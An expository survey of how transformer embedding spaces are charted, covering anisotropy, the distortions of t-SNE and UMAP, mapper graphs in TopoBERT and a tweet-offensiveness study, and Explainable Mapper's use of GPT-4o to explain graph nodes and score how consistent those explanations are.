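# Charting the Embedding Spaces of Transformers with Perturbations, Topology and Manifolds

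## Embeddings, their geometry and what it means to perturb them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer computes with numbers, so it first turns each word or word fragment of a text into a long list of numbers, a vector called an embedding. These numbers can be used as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and the space containing all these points is the model's embedding space. The model learns these positions during training, and words with related meanings or similar grammatical roles often end up close together.

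To chart this arrangement, some researchers draw it as a graph of overlapping clusters. Others change a word, a vector or the model's weights and record what moves. Still others count the holes in the cloud of points or test whether it forms a smooth surface. No one can look directly at a space with hundreds of dimensions, so each of these charts is an interpretation, and each needs some way to tell if it is wrong.

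### From text to vectors

Much of the research on embedding geometry uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that is small by present standards. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*).

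For each token, the model then looks up a row of 768 numbers in its input table. This row, the token embedding, is the same in every sentence. The table holds about 23 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters. BERT adds two vectors to the token embedding, one for the token's position and one that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two text passages. The sum goes into the first layer.

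Each layer recomputes every token's vector. It uses attention to mix in information from the vectors of other tokens, on both sides in BERT but only to the left in GPT models, and outputs a new vector of the same size. These outputs are the contextual embeddings, which many papers call hidden states or activations. A sentence of ten tokens has ten token embeddings and, over twelve layers, 120 contextual ones. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and adjusted the weights so that the model predicted the originals. A second task was to predict whether one passage followed another. Neither objective is defined in terms of distances or neighbours, so whatever geometry the space has is a by-product of training.

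In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared occurrences of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. The token embedding of "dog" is identical in both, but the contextual embeddings differ, and on average they differ more in higher layers. The embeddings of words like "the", "of" and "to" varied most, rather than those of words with many dictionary senses, which suggests that the variety of contexts matters more than the number of meanings. After a correction for the general similarity of all vectors in a layer, a single fixed vector per word could account on average for less than 5 per cent of the variation among that word's contextual embeddings, so a word in a given layer corresponds to a scatter of points rather than a single one.

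Researchers who want a single point for each word in embedding space have to construct it. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) uses two methods. One averages a word's contextual embeddings over many sentences, and the other feeds the model the word alone, between its start and separator markers. The two methods can give different results, as a later example shows.

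Embeddings are dense, meaning that most of their entries are non-zero. In a sparse code, such as a list of 30,000 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position for "dog", each entry has an obvious meaning. Training doesn't reserve the coordinates of a dense vector for particular features, so information about a word's tense, topic or position can be spread over many coordinates, and one coordinate can help encode many things. Researchers therefore mostly study relations between whole vectors.

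### Length, distance and angle

Take vectors of two numbers: $u = (3, 4)$, $v = (6, 8)$ and $w = (4, 3)$. The length of a vector (its L2 norm) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so $u$ has length 5, $v$ has length 10 and $w$ has length 5. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the length of their difference: 5 between $u$ and $v$, and about 1.41 between $u$ and $w$. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares directions only:

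$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here $\cos(u,v) = 50/50 = 1$ and $\cos(u,w) = 24/25 = 0.96$, so $u$ is closer to $v$ by cosine, although it is closer to $w$ by distance. Which vector is more similar to $u$ therefore depends on the measure chosen.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure, but it can be high even for unrelated words. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine between two random words would average about 0. Ethayarajh found averages well above that in nearly every layer of three models, including about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer. The vectors seemed to occupy a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy.

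Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this to a few coordinates. The numerator of the cosine formula is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. In the eleventh layer of BERT, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for 88 per cent of that average. Removing it almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar, and the new similarities explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones ($r^2 = 0.046$).

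For example, the vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$ point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding a third coordinate of 100 to both changes their cosine to 0.995.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model relies on these "rogue" coordinates as heavily as cosine similarity does. They set coordinates to zero and measured how far the model's word predictions shifted. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. To correct for this, they standardized the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity.

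The problem persists in newer models, though its size varies greatly. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next highest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites work on large language models in which single coordinates reach values in the thousands. A claim that two embeddings are close is therefore hard to assess without knowing the layer, the measure and whether the embeddings were standardized first.

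### Neighbourhoods, local dimension and manifolds

The neighbourhood of a point is either all the points within some radius of it or a fixed number of its nearest points. For the token "ashamed" in a BERT model, *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) lists "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid" as the nearest entries in the input table. Opposites such as "proud" and "ashamed" occur in similar sentences, so tokens can be close in this space without having the same meaning.

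BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, but the points near a given vector may spread in far fewer independent directions. The number of these directions is the local dimension at that point. For example, beads on a wire sit in three-dimensional space, but each bead's neighbours lie only along the wire, so the local dimension is one. Dust on a tabletop has a local dimension of two because it spreads across a surface.

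A manifold is a space that, near every point, looks like flat space of one fixed dimension. A loop of wire is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one, since a small enough patch of it is nearly flat. A lollipop shape, a disc with a stick attached, is not a manifold because the disc is two-dimensional, the stick is one-dimensional, and the shape looks like neither where they join. Many data analysis methods assume that the data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, but whether token embeddings do must be tested experimentally.

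### Flattening the space to two dimensions

Researchers usually view an embedding space by reducing it to a two-dimensional scatter plot. The literature also calls these plots embeddings, but we call them plots here. Three methods are most common. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The plot shows the first two. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that no other linear projection to two dimensions keeps more of the variance. The plot loses all variation in the other directions, so two groups that differ only along the third component overlap. A rogue coordinate with very high variance is also likely to dominate the first axis.

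The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, give up on large-scale distances and try to keep neighbours together. For each pair of points at distance $d_{ij}$ in the original space, t-SNE computes an affinity

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

which is high for near neighbours and close to zero for the rest. A setting called perplexity fixes the widths $\sigma_i$ and so, roughly, how many neighbours count. The algorithm computes similar affinities for points in the plane and shifts those points until the two sets match as well as it can manage. UMAP instead builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout with a similar graph.

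Because the width adapts to each point, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. *t-viSNE* (2020) shows this with three artificial clusters of different density, which look different in a PCA plot but practically identical in a t-SNE plot. t-SNE-type methods can also separate points that are close together in the original data. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) documents such breaks, which produce small spurious clusters in arbitrary places. PCA avoids these breaks because it is a continuous map, so nearby points stay nearby.

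The best-documented distortion is in how separate the clusters look. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) starts from a property of the formula above. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies both numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the affinities and the set of plots that t-SNE can produce stay the same. Suppose that points lie 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4 per cent. The clusters have almost vanished, but the plot still shows them as clearly as before. Bergam and colleagues built a dataset like this to match a real one of 2,638 cells, and the two t-SNE plots were nearly indistinguishable. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so the plot still correctly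 shows which points are nearest to each other, but it doesn't reliably show how much nearer they are.

They also tested embeddings that RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, produced for 2,225 BBC news articles. In these embeddings, the articles group into five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, placed to disrupt the neighbour relations, halved the t-SNE plot's score for topic separation. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower the score, because t-SNE folded them into the existing clusters. The first result is a worst case, since ordinary text is unlikely to contain points placed to cause disruption. The second is more worrying for everyday use. UMAP was less sensitive to a single disruptive point, but it also produced convincing clusters for the impostor dataset.

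Some of the distortion in two-dimensional plots is unavoidable. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points. For these graphs, two dimensions are too few once the dataset is large. A particular cloud of embeddings could be an exception, but someone would have to show that it is.

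In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier evaluations that both methods are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distance, density or how well classes separate. The results of Bergam and colleagues suggest otherwise about outliers, at least for t-SNE. In a sample of financial transactions, t-SNE mixed fraudulent users in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart. De Bodt and colleagues treat such plots mainly as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests, which seems about right. The mapper graphs in the next two cases are partly a response to these distortions.

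### Four things to perturb

A plot shows where points lie, but not what their positions depend on. To find that out, researchers have to make a small, deliberate change, called a perturbation, and observe its effect. In work on embeddings, they can do this in four places.

- **The sentence.** A researcher rewrites or paraphrases the text around a word, or deletes parts of it, and checks what happens to the embeddings or to an explanation of them. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, in *Explainable Mapper*, use language models to do the rewriting.
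- **A single token.** Conti and colleagues replace one token by the vocabulary entry with the highest cosine similarity, such as "ashamed" by "embarrassed", leave the rest alone, and measure how far the sentence's embeddings move.
- **A vector.** The text stays the same and the researcher edits numbers inside the model, as Timkey and van Schijndel did when they set one coordinate to zero.
- **The weights.** Further training changes the model itself, and the same text then yields different embeddings. Sevastjanova and colleagues attach adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained for one task, to BERT and compare the results.

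After an adapter meant to remove gender bias was added to a model, many words embedded without context, even names of countries, moved closer to female than to male pronouns. But in the contextual embeddings from real sentences, the adapter had effectively removed the gender information. The apparent new bias was an artefact of embedding words alone, an input quite unlike the sentences the model normally processes.

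The four kinds of perturbation differ in how likely they are to produce inputs or activations that are off-distribution, meaning unlike any in ordinary use. A careful paraphrase is still normal text. A token swap may leave a sentence that no one would write, although Conti and colleagues choose near-synonyms to limit this. An edited vector may be one that no sentence would produce, and we may then learn little from the model's response about how it normally works.

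This research often describes the quality of explanations in terms of stability and faithfulness. An explanation is stable if it stays the same under small changes to the input. It is faithful if it describes what the model actually represents or does, which a stable explanation may fail to do.

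## TopoBERT: drawing BERT's word embeddings as a graph

A t-SNE or UMAP plot has to give every embedding a position on the page, which causes much of its distortion. The mapper algorithm draws a graph instead. It sorts the embeddings into small overlapping clusters in the original space, draws one node per cluster, and joins two nodes when their clusters share a point. The nodes' positions on the screen have no meaning. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced mapper in 2007. In *TopoBERT*, Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2022) applied it to BERT and two related models to see how contextual embeddings change during fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task.

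### The mapper algorithm and its settings

Mapper takes a cloud of points and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a lens, a function that gives each point a single number.
2. Cover the range of lens values with intervals that overlap.
3. For each interval, take the points whose lens values fall inside it and cluster them by their distances in the full space.
4. Draw a node for each cluster.
5. Join two nodes with an edge if at least one point belongs to both clusters. This can happen because a point whose lens value lies in an overlap takes part in the clustering of both intervals.

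Mapper doesn't specify a clustering method. TopoBERT uses DBSCAN, which has two settings of its own. The first, ε, is the maximum distance between neighbours. The second, minPts, is the minimum number of points, including itself, that a point must have within ε to be a core point. DBSCAN puts core points within ε of each other in the same cluster, adds any other point within ε of a core point to that core point's cluster, and discards the rest as noise.

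| Setting | Effect | TopoBERT's default |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Decides along which quantity mapper slices the data | Vector length (L2 norm) |
| Number of intervals | More intervals give smaller clusters | 50 |
| Overlap of neighbouring intervals | More overlap gives more edges | 50 per cent |
| minPts | A higher value discards more points | 3 |
| ε | A larger value merges clusters | Estimated from the data |

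TopoBERT estimates ε with the elbow method, which sorts the points by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour, plots those distances, and takes the value where the curve bends sharply upwards. Rathore and colleagues set the number of intervals and the overlap by hand. They chose vector length as the lens because it had given meaningful results on an image classifier's activations, and they call choosing the best lens an open problem. Length may be a risky choice for BERT because a few rogue coordinates with very large values, like those Timkey and van Schijndel found, can make up most of a vector's length. Mapper would then slice the data mainly by those coordinates.

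Other Mapper users choose differently. In *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique*, Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli (2025) found that the most common lens in the articles they reviewed was PCA, and the most common clustering methods were hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), which describes a tool for comparing explanations of model predictions, warns that too many intervals or too little overlap can break the graph into many loosely connected nodes, while too much overlap tangles it.

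### A fork that turns into a line

An example with seven points in the plane shows how much depends on these settings. The points A(1, 0), B(2, 0), C(3, 0), D(4, 1), E(4, −1), F(5, 2) and G(5, −2) form a stem that splits into two branches. The lens is the first coordinate, and the intervals are [1, 3.2], [2.8, 4.2] and [3.8, 5]. The clustering rule links any two points less than 1.5 apart and puts points in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them.

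- The interval [1, 3.2] contains A, B and C. Neighbours are 1 apart, so they form the cluster {A, B, C}.
- The interval [2.8, 4.2] contains C, D and E. D and E are 2 apart, too far for a link, but each is 1.41 from C, so the cluster is {C, D, E}.
- The interval [3.8, 5] contains D, E, F and G. D links to F and E links to G, both at 1.41. Nothing connects the two pairs now that C is outside the interval, so there are two clusters, {D, F} and {E, G}.

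The graph therefore has four nodes. The node {C, D, E} shares C with {A, B, C}, D with {D, F} and E with {E, G}, so three edges meet there and the graph forks.

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.1 links D and E, which are 2 apart, so the interval [3.8, 5] yields one cluster, {D, E, F, G}. The graph becomes a line of three nodes, although no point has moved. The fork also disappears if the threshold stays at 1.5 and the points are clustered using DBSCAN with TopoBERT's default minPts of 3. None of the four points in the last interval has two neighbours there, so DBSCAN discards them all as noise, which removes both branches.

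Loops are just as fragile. Suppose we add H(6, 1), I(6, −1) and J(7, 0), which bring the branches back together, and a fourth interval [4.8, 7]. At the original threshold, this interval gives a single cluster {F, G, H, I, J}, which shares F with one branch and G with the other, so the graph has a loop. The loop is correct if the points come from a ring, but they could also come from a filled disc whose middle the sample happened to miss. A single extra point at (5, 0) would link D to E, merge the two branches and remove the loop.

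Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) measured this in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, using shapes with known loops. For one shape, a rolled-up sheet with a hole cut in it, they accepted one or two loops as correct. Mapper drew one loop when the cover had 8 or 15 intervals, but 11 loops when it had 25. A finer cover leaves fewer points in each interval, so accidental gaps start to split the clusters. Such gaps could easily produce a small loop or short branch in a graph of word embeddings too.

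### Ball mapper

*Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019) proposed a variant without a lens. It picks centres among the data points until every point lies within a fixed radius of some centre, makes the ball of that radius around each centre a node, and joins two nodes if their balls share a data point. The radius is the only number to choose.

On the seven points, with radius 1.5 and centres picked in alphabetical order, the balls are {A, B}, {B, C, D, E}, {D, F} and {E, G}, and the graph is again a fork. If the algorithm starts with B instead, the balls are {A, B, C}, {C, D, F} and {C, E, G}. All three contain C, so every pair has an edge and the graph is a triangle, even though the data has no hole corresponding to this loop. The order in which the algorithm reads the data also matters, and *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing both kinds of graph for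 a range of settings and orderings.

In the tests by Sen and colleagues, ball mapper drew 63 loops on a noisy circle at radius 0.1, the correct single loop at 0.2, and 16 at 0.35. On 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each a vector of 64 numbers, it drew 11,054 loops. Embeddings have far more than 64 coordinates, so counting loops in a ball mapper graph of them would probably reveal little about their shape. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) treats the graph only as a description of which balls overlap and claims no guarantee that it recovers the shape of the data.

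### Choosing the settings by statistics

Researchers often respond to these problems by keeping the settings at which the graph stays stable. MOUNTAINEER selects its parameters this way, and *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) defines a score for finding reliable ranges. But a stable graph can still be wrong. In Sen and colleagues' tests on the rolled-up sheet, ball mapper's loop count varied less across 50 random resamples (8.8 per cent relative to its mean) than ordinary mapper's (14.9 per cent), yet ball mapper drew hundreds of loops even though the sheet has none.

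Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, instead define what the graph should look like. Imagine slicing a smooth shape at every lens value and shrinking each connected piece of each slice to a point. The result is the Reeb graph. For a doughnut standing on its edge, sliced by height, it is a loop with a short stalk above and below. Carrière and colleagues treat the mapper graph as an estimate of the Reeb graph and derive settings from the data:

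- The linking distance $\delta$ comes from subsampling. Draw a random subset, find the data point farthest from it, and use that distance. In their experiments they averaged it over 100 subsets.
- The overlap $g$ is a fixed share of the interval length between a third and a half. They used 40 per cent.
- The interval length $r$ must be just above $V(\delta)/g$, where $V(\delta)$ is the largest difference in lens value between any two points no more than $\delta$ apart.

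The last rule makes the overlap, $gr$, wider than the lens gap between any two linked points, so no link can jump across an overlap and leave two clusters unjoined. For a lens such as a coordinate or a PCA component, if the sample is also dense enough and $\delta$ is small enough compared with the curvature of the shape, the start and end of each branch or loop along the lens are off by at most $r + 2\delta$.

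For the fork, $\delta$ is 1.5 and linked points differ by up to 1 in lens value, so at 40 per cent overlap $r$ must exceed 2.5. The possible error is more than $2.5 + 3 = 5.5$, which is larger than the lens's whole range, from 1 to 5. Seven points are therefore too few for the theory to guarantee any branch.

Carrière and colleagues decided which features to trust by resampling each dataset 100 times, rebuilding the graph each time, and recording how far its branches and loops shifted. They flagged any feature so short that a shift of this size could erase it. In medical data on 145 people, some with diabetes, two branches passed at the 85 per cent level. Mapper produced the expected loop from 72 photographs of a toy duck taken from different angles, but there were too few images for the test to confirm it. In a noisy crater-shaped dataset, the test flagged the small loops that were probably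 due to noise.

This theory is less useful for word embeddings than one would hope. It assumes that the data come from a smooth manifold, which is in doubt for tokens, and it covers clustering by simple links rather than DBSCAN. Carrière and colleagues also leave open whether the resampling test is valid for mapper. The error shrinks roughly as $(1/n)^{1/b}$ for $n$ points from data of intrinsic dimension $b$, so halving it takes about $2^b$ times as many points, or about a thousand times when $b$ is 10. Rathore and colleagues cite this work but do not use it for TopoBERT.

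### What TopoBERT's graphs showed

Rathore and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which have 768-number embeddings, and BERT-Tiny, which has 128-number embeddings and only 4.4 million parameters. Two of the tasks were to sort prepositions into categories of meaning such as "Cost", "Topic" or "Identity", one using a labelling scheme called role and the other a scheme called function. In both, each point in the graph is the embedding of one preposition in one sentence. The third task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, and each point is the two words' embeddings placed end to end. TopoBERT saved the weights every 5 updates for the two larger models and every 15 for BERT-Tiny, and it can draw a graph for any layer at any of these saved points in training.

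Each node appears as a pie chart of the labels inside it. To put a number on how mixed a node is, Rathore and colleagues define its purity as

$$p = 1 - \frac{H(\text{labels in the node})}{H(\text{even mix})}$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly labels are spread. A node with a single label has purity 1 and an even mix of all labels has purity 0. With four possible labels, a node split evenly between two of them has purity 0.5.

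On the preposition-role task, BERT-base's graphs for layers 9 and 12 each began as one large chain of nodes with mixed labels, plus some isolated nodes. After 176 updates, they had become separate chains, most with a single label. Layer 1's graph hardly changed. In the final layer, purity rose a lot between updates 5 and 70, but only slightly more by update 175. BERT-Tiny's final graph still had several long mixed chains in the middle, which is consistent with its weaker performance.

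The chains themselves need not mean much. With length as the lens, mapper cuts a compact cluster into a chain of overlapping slices whenever its vectors differ enough in length. The separation of different labels into different chains is informative. A t-SNE plot of layer 12 also shows that separation, as Rathore and colleagues point out, although it doesn't show which clusters overlap.

Average node purity also tracks accuracy on held-out sentences, with a reported correlation of 0.930 at layer 9. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rise early in fine-tuning and then level off, and any two curves of that shape correlate strongly.

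A better test is whether the graph can predict individual mistakes. For each held-out preposition, the researchers found the nearest training example and predicted that the model would be right if that example's node had high purity. About 80 per cent of the model's answers were correct, so always predicting "right" has a precision of 80 per cent. The purity rule was consistently more precise, though it missed some correct answers. It is unclear whether the graph is needed for this, because they did not compare the rule with simply checking whether the nearest training examples share a label.

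### How much reading the graphs needed

The graph shows that a chain has mixed labels, but a person has to find out why. In layer 9 of BERT-base, one chain combined the labels "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme", which have little to do with each other. A user had to open the nodes and read the sentences to see that they were all about money. In RoBERTa-base, a chain of uses of "as" had sentences that began with the "as" phrase at one end and other sentences further along, though all were labelled "Identity". In the grammar task, adjective–noun pairs and noun–noun pairs shared a node and then branched apart.

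These readings are plausible, but *TopoBERT* does not test them. Anyone who looks at enough nodes will find some with a neat theme, and the paper does not report how many had none. During development, two computational linguists asked for ways to look more closely at the data behind each node, including the label of every embedding in it. Five NLP researchers with three to seven years of experience then took a one-hour tutorial and were interviewed for one to two and a half hours. They liked the tool, and two of them argued over whether purer and longer chains indicate a more robust model. Rathore and colleagues collected opinions but did not measure whether users' explanations were correct or whether two users would explain the same chain the same way. *Explainable Mapper* uses language models to interpret the graph and also tries to check their explanations.

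### Regions of agreement where people disagree

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, applied mapper to a task with uncertain labels. Their dataset, MD-Offense, has 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. Five American annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority vote became its label. Rair and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on tweets of all agreement levels, then drew separate graphs for test tweets on which three, four or all five annotators agreed.

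Each point is a whole tweet, represented by the final-layer vector of the marker token at the start of the text. This vector of 1,024 numbers is the input to the model's classifier. The six lenses were the line between the average vectors of the two classes, the first principal component, the greatest cosine distance to any training tweet, vector length and two random directions. All graphs had 40 intervals with 30 per cent overlap. HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to local density, clustered the tweets, with a minimum of two per cluster.

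Their main measure is component purity. A component is a set of nodes connected by edges, and they interpret it as a region of the embedding space. Its purity is the share of its tweets that have its most common label. A tweet that belongs to two nodes counts twice. If a component has one node with 9 non-offensive tweets out of 10 and another with 5 out of 5, its purity is 14/15, or 93 per cent. They computed purity with the annotators' majority labels and again with the model's predictions, and counted the components that reached 90 per cent.

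| Annotators in agreement | Test tweets | Offensive | Model accuracy | Components at least 90% pure by annotators' label | Components at least 90% pure by model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 45.1% | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 909 | 39.6% | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 1,292 | 21.1% | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

The purity figures are averages over the six lenses. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model gives one label to a whole region even where people disagree, and seems to classify by region rather than by individual tweet. In one of their examples from mixed components, the model gave a non-offensive label, with 96.4 per cent confidence, to a tweet accusing Florida's governor of trying to kill people, though three of the five annotators had found it offensive.

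### What the purity is compared with

The classifier computes its prediction from the same vector that the graph charts, so two tweets with nearly identical vectors will get the same prediction unless the decision boundary runs between them. Annotators, by contrast, label tweets without using the vector. High purity by prediction means that few clusters straddle the boundary, which can happen even if the model doesn't treat regions as units.

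The low purity by annotators' label on the most disputed tweets largely follows from the model's accuracy. If a region has a single predicted label and the model is right 61.5 per cent of the time, then on average about 38 per cent of the tweets in it carry the other label, so few regions could reach 90 per cent purity. The contrast between 98.0 and 31.5 per cent therefore adds little to the fact that the model often disagrees with the majority label on tweets that split the annotators three to two.

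The result is still not guaranteed by construction, as the other models show. For the most disputed tweets, only 59.2 per cent of BERT-base's components and 62.8 per cent of DistilBERT's were pure by prediction, although both models were almost as accurate as RoBERTa-Large. Rair and colleagues describe the pattern as the same across models, which is true of the gap between the two purities but not of the near-perfect purity by prediction. RoBERTa-Large seems to separate its two predictions unusually sharply in the last layer, at least at these settings.

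As baselines, Rair and colleagues used the two random lenses and the model before fine-tuning. On the most disputed tweets, the random lenses gave 95.5 and 94.7 per cent purity by prediction, close to the 97.5 to 100 per cent of the other four. So the finding doesn't depend on a lens designed to separate the classes, and such a lens adds little to it. Purity by annotators' label rose with fine-tuning at every agreement level, but least on the disputed tweets.

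A comparison with shuffled labels is missing. Only 21.1 per cent of the unanimous tweets are offensive, so two of them picked at random share a label 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the most disputed tweets. Part of the rise from 31.5 to 81.8 per cent would therefore occur even if the clusters were unrelated to the labels. Shuffling the labels while keeping the graph fixed would show how large that part is. The number of components matters too, since a cluster of two tweets can count as much as one of two hundred.

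HDBSCAN also discards some points before purity is calculated. After fine-tuning, it discarded 20 to 27 per cent of the tweets under the two lenses most closely aligned with the classes. Rair and colleagues suggest that these were often ambiguous tweets near the boundary, and leaving them out makes the remaining regions look purer. But this can't fully explain the purity, because under the lens based on distance to the training tweets, HDBSCAN discarded only 3.8 per cent of the most disputed tweets and every component was still pure by prediction.

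Rair and colleagues also argue that UMAP flattens some of the structure, because a UMAP plot shows the offensive tweets as one compact group while the mapper graph splits them into many regions. But they chose 40 intervals after looking at the graphs, having found that more than 50 broke the graphs into fragments and fewer than 30 merged distinct regions, so the number of regions is partly a result of that choice. They advise reading such patterns as comparisons between conditions rather than as fixed facts about the geometry. By that standard, the change with fine-tuning is much better supported than the division of offensive tweets into many regions.

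## Explainable Mapper: language models that explain the graph and test the explanation

TopoBERT's users had to read the sentences in each node themselves, but the graph of a single BERT layer can have hundreds of nodes. In *Explainable Mapper*, Yan and colleagues have OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read the sentences instead. GPT-4o describes what the sentences in one part of the graph have in common. It then makes small edits to the sentences and describes the edited versions, and the system scores how similar the two descriptions are.

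The July 2025 preprint by Yan and colleagues had case studies on a single fine-tuned BERT model. The 2026 version adds other models, including the newer ModernBERT, and a study with six experts. The explaining and checking routines, which both versions call "agents", are fixed prompts combined with some calculation, and they do not plan or decide anything on their own.

### Five parts of the graph, three operations

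Explainable Mapper mostly builds its graphs as TopoBERT does, with vector length as the lens. Users can ask it to explain five kinds of graph element.

| Element | What it is | What GPT-4o describes |
|---|---|---|
| Node | One cluster of embeddings | What the uses of its words have in common |
| Edge | The link between two clusters that share embeddings | How usage shifts from one cluster to the other |
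| Path | The shortest chain of nodes between two chosen nodes | How usage changes along the chain |
| Component | A set of connected nodes, cut off from the rest | What the uses of its words have in common |
| Trajectory | A series of edited sentences leading from one node to another | How usage changes along the series |

Yan and colleagues leave out loops because, as Carrière and colleagues had shown, small ones can be artefacts.

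The system has three operations. Summarising describes one element. Comparing describes the similarities and differences between two elements of the same type. Perturbing makes small edits to a sentence but keeps the focus word, the word whose embedding appears in the graph.

To summarise a node, Yan and colleagues give GPT-4o the node's sentences with the focus word in brackets. They prompt it to act as a linguist and to consider part of speech, surrounding words, tone, subject and meaning. GPT-4o returns three keywords and a text of at most 50 words. Yan and colleagues refined the prompt, which is printed in their supplement, by trial and error, for instance by adding a request for concrete examples.

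GPT-4o describes a list of sentences without receiving their embeddings or the distances between them, and it would probably describe a randomly chosen list just as fluently. When it summarises a node, it receives only that node's sentences, so the summary can't establish whether a shared feature is specific to the node or common to the whole dataset. Comparing provides a contrast, but only with one other element that the user picks.

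The path prompt is more leading because it presents the clusters as a sequence over time and asks how usage evolves from one to the next. A language model asked this will usually describe a development, even though the nodes of a mapper graph have no order in time and a path can be read from either end.

### How the system computes the consistency score

The check on a node, edge, path or component has five steps.

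1. GPT-4o writes five variants of each sentence. Each variant either replaces one word other than the focus word or rephrases the sentence without changing its meaning. The prompt rules out adding a negation.
2. The model under study, such as BERT, embeds the focus word in each variant.
3. The system looks for a variant that stays in the node. It keeps a variant if the new embedding's average distance to the node's embeddings is smaller than the average distance between pairs of embeddings in the node.
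4. GPT-4o explains the retained variants, using the same prompt as for the originals.
5. MiniLM, a small language model, turns each of the two explanations into a vector. The cosine similarity of these vectors is the consistency score.

The paper mostly describes one-token changes, but three of the five sample variants in the prompt are rephrasings. For a sentence about perfect picnic weather, with "weather" as the focus word, one sample changes "perfect" to "great" and another reorders the sentence to begin with "Today's weather".

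The rule in step 3 is strict enough to discard a variant even when the edit doesn't move the sentence's embedding. For example, a node might have six embeddings on a line, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average distance between pairs is 35/15, or about 2.33. A variant at position 2.4 is on average 1.5 from the six points, so the system keeps it. A variant at 7 is on average 4.5 away, so the system discards it. If an edit to the sentence at position 0 leaves its embedding there, the variant's average distance from the six points is 15/6, or 2.5, so the system discards it too.

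The rule therefore favours variants near the centre of a cluster. The strength of this bias depends on the cluster's shape, but sentences at the edge are always at a disadvantage, and they often show where a pattern stops. The rule also doesn't use vector length or DBSCAN, so a variant can pass even if mapper would have put it in another node.

Explaining and checking a node takes about three seconds, and the system does this in advance for every node and component. A layer has on average 360 nodes and 56 components in the fine-tuned BERT, and 823 nodes and 487 components in BERT-base on a larger dataset. The keywords appear as labels on the graph, darker for higher scores, and the system hides lower-scoring labels that would overlap with higher-scoring ones. Users can also request new explanations, each with its own score, until they get one they like. The score therefore influences which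 explanations people read, and if they pick the highest-scoring of several, its score will be partly due to chance.

### What a high score can miss

Yan and colleagues state that the score measures robustness under small edits, not correctness. They call it a coarse signal and tell users to check explanations against the sentences. The design suggests that robustness is a weak guide to correctness.

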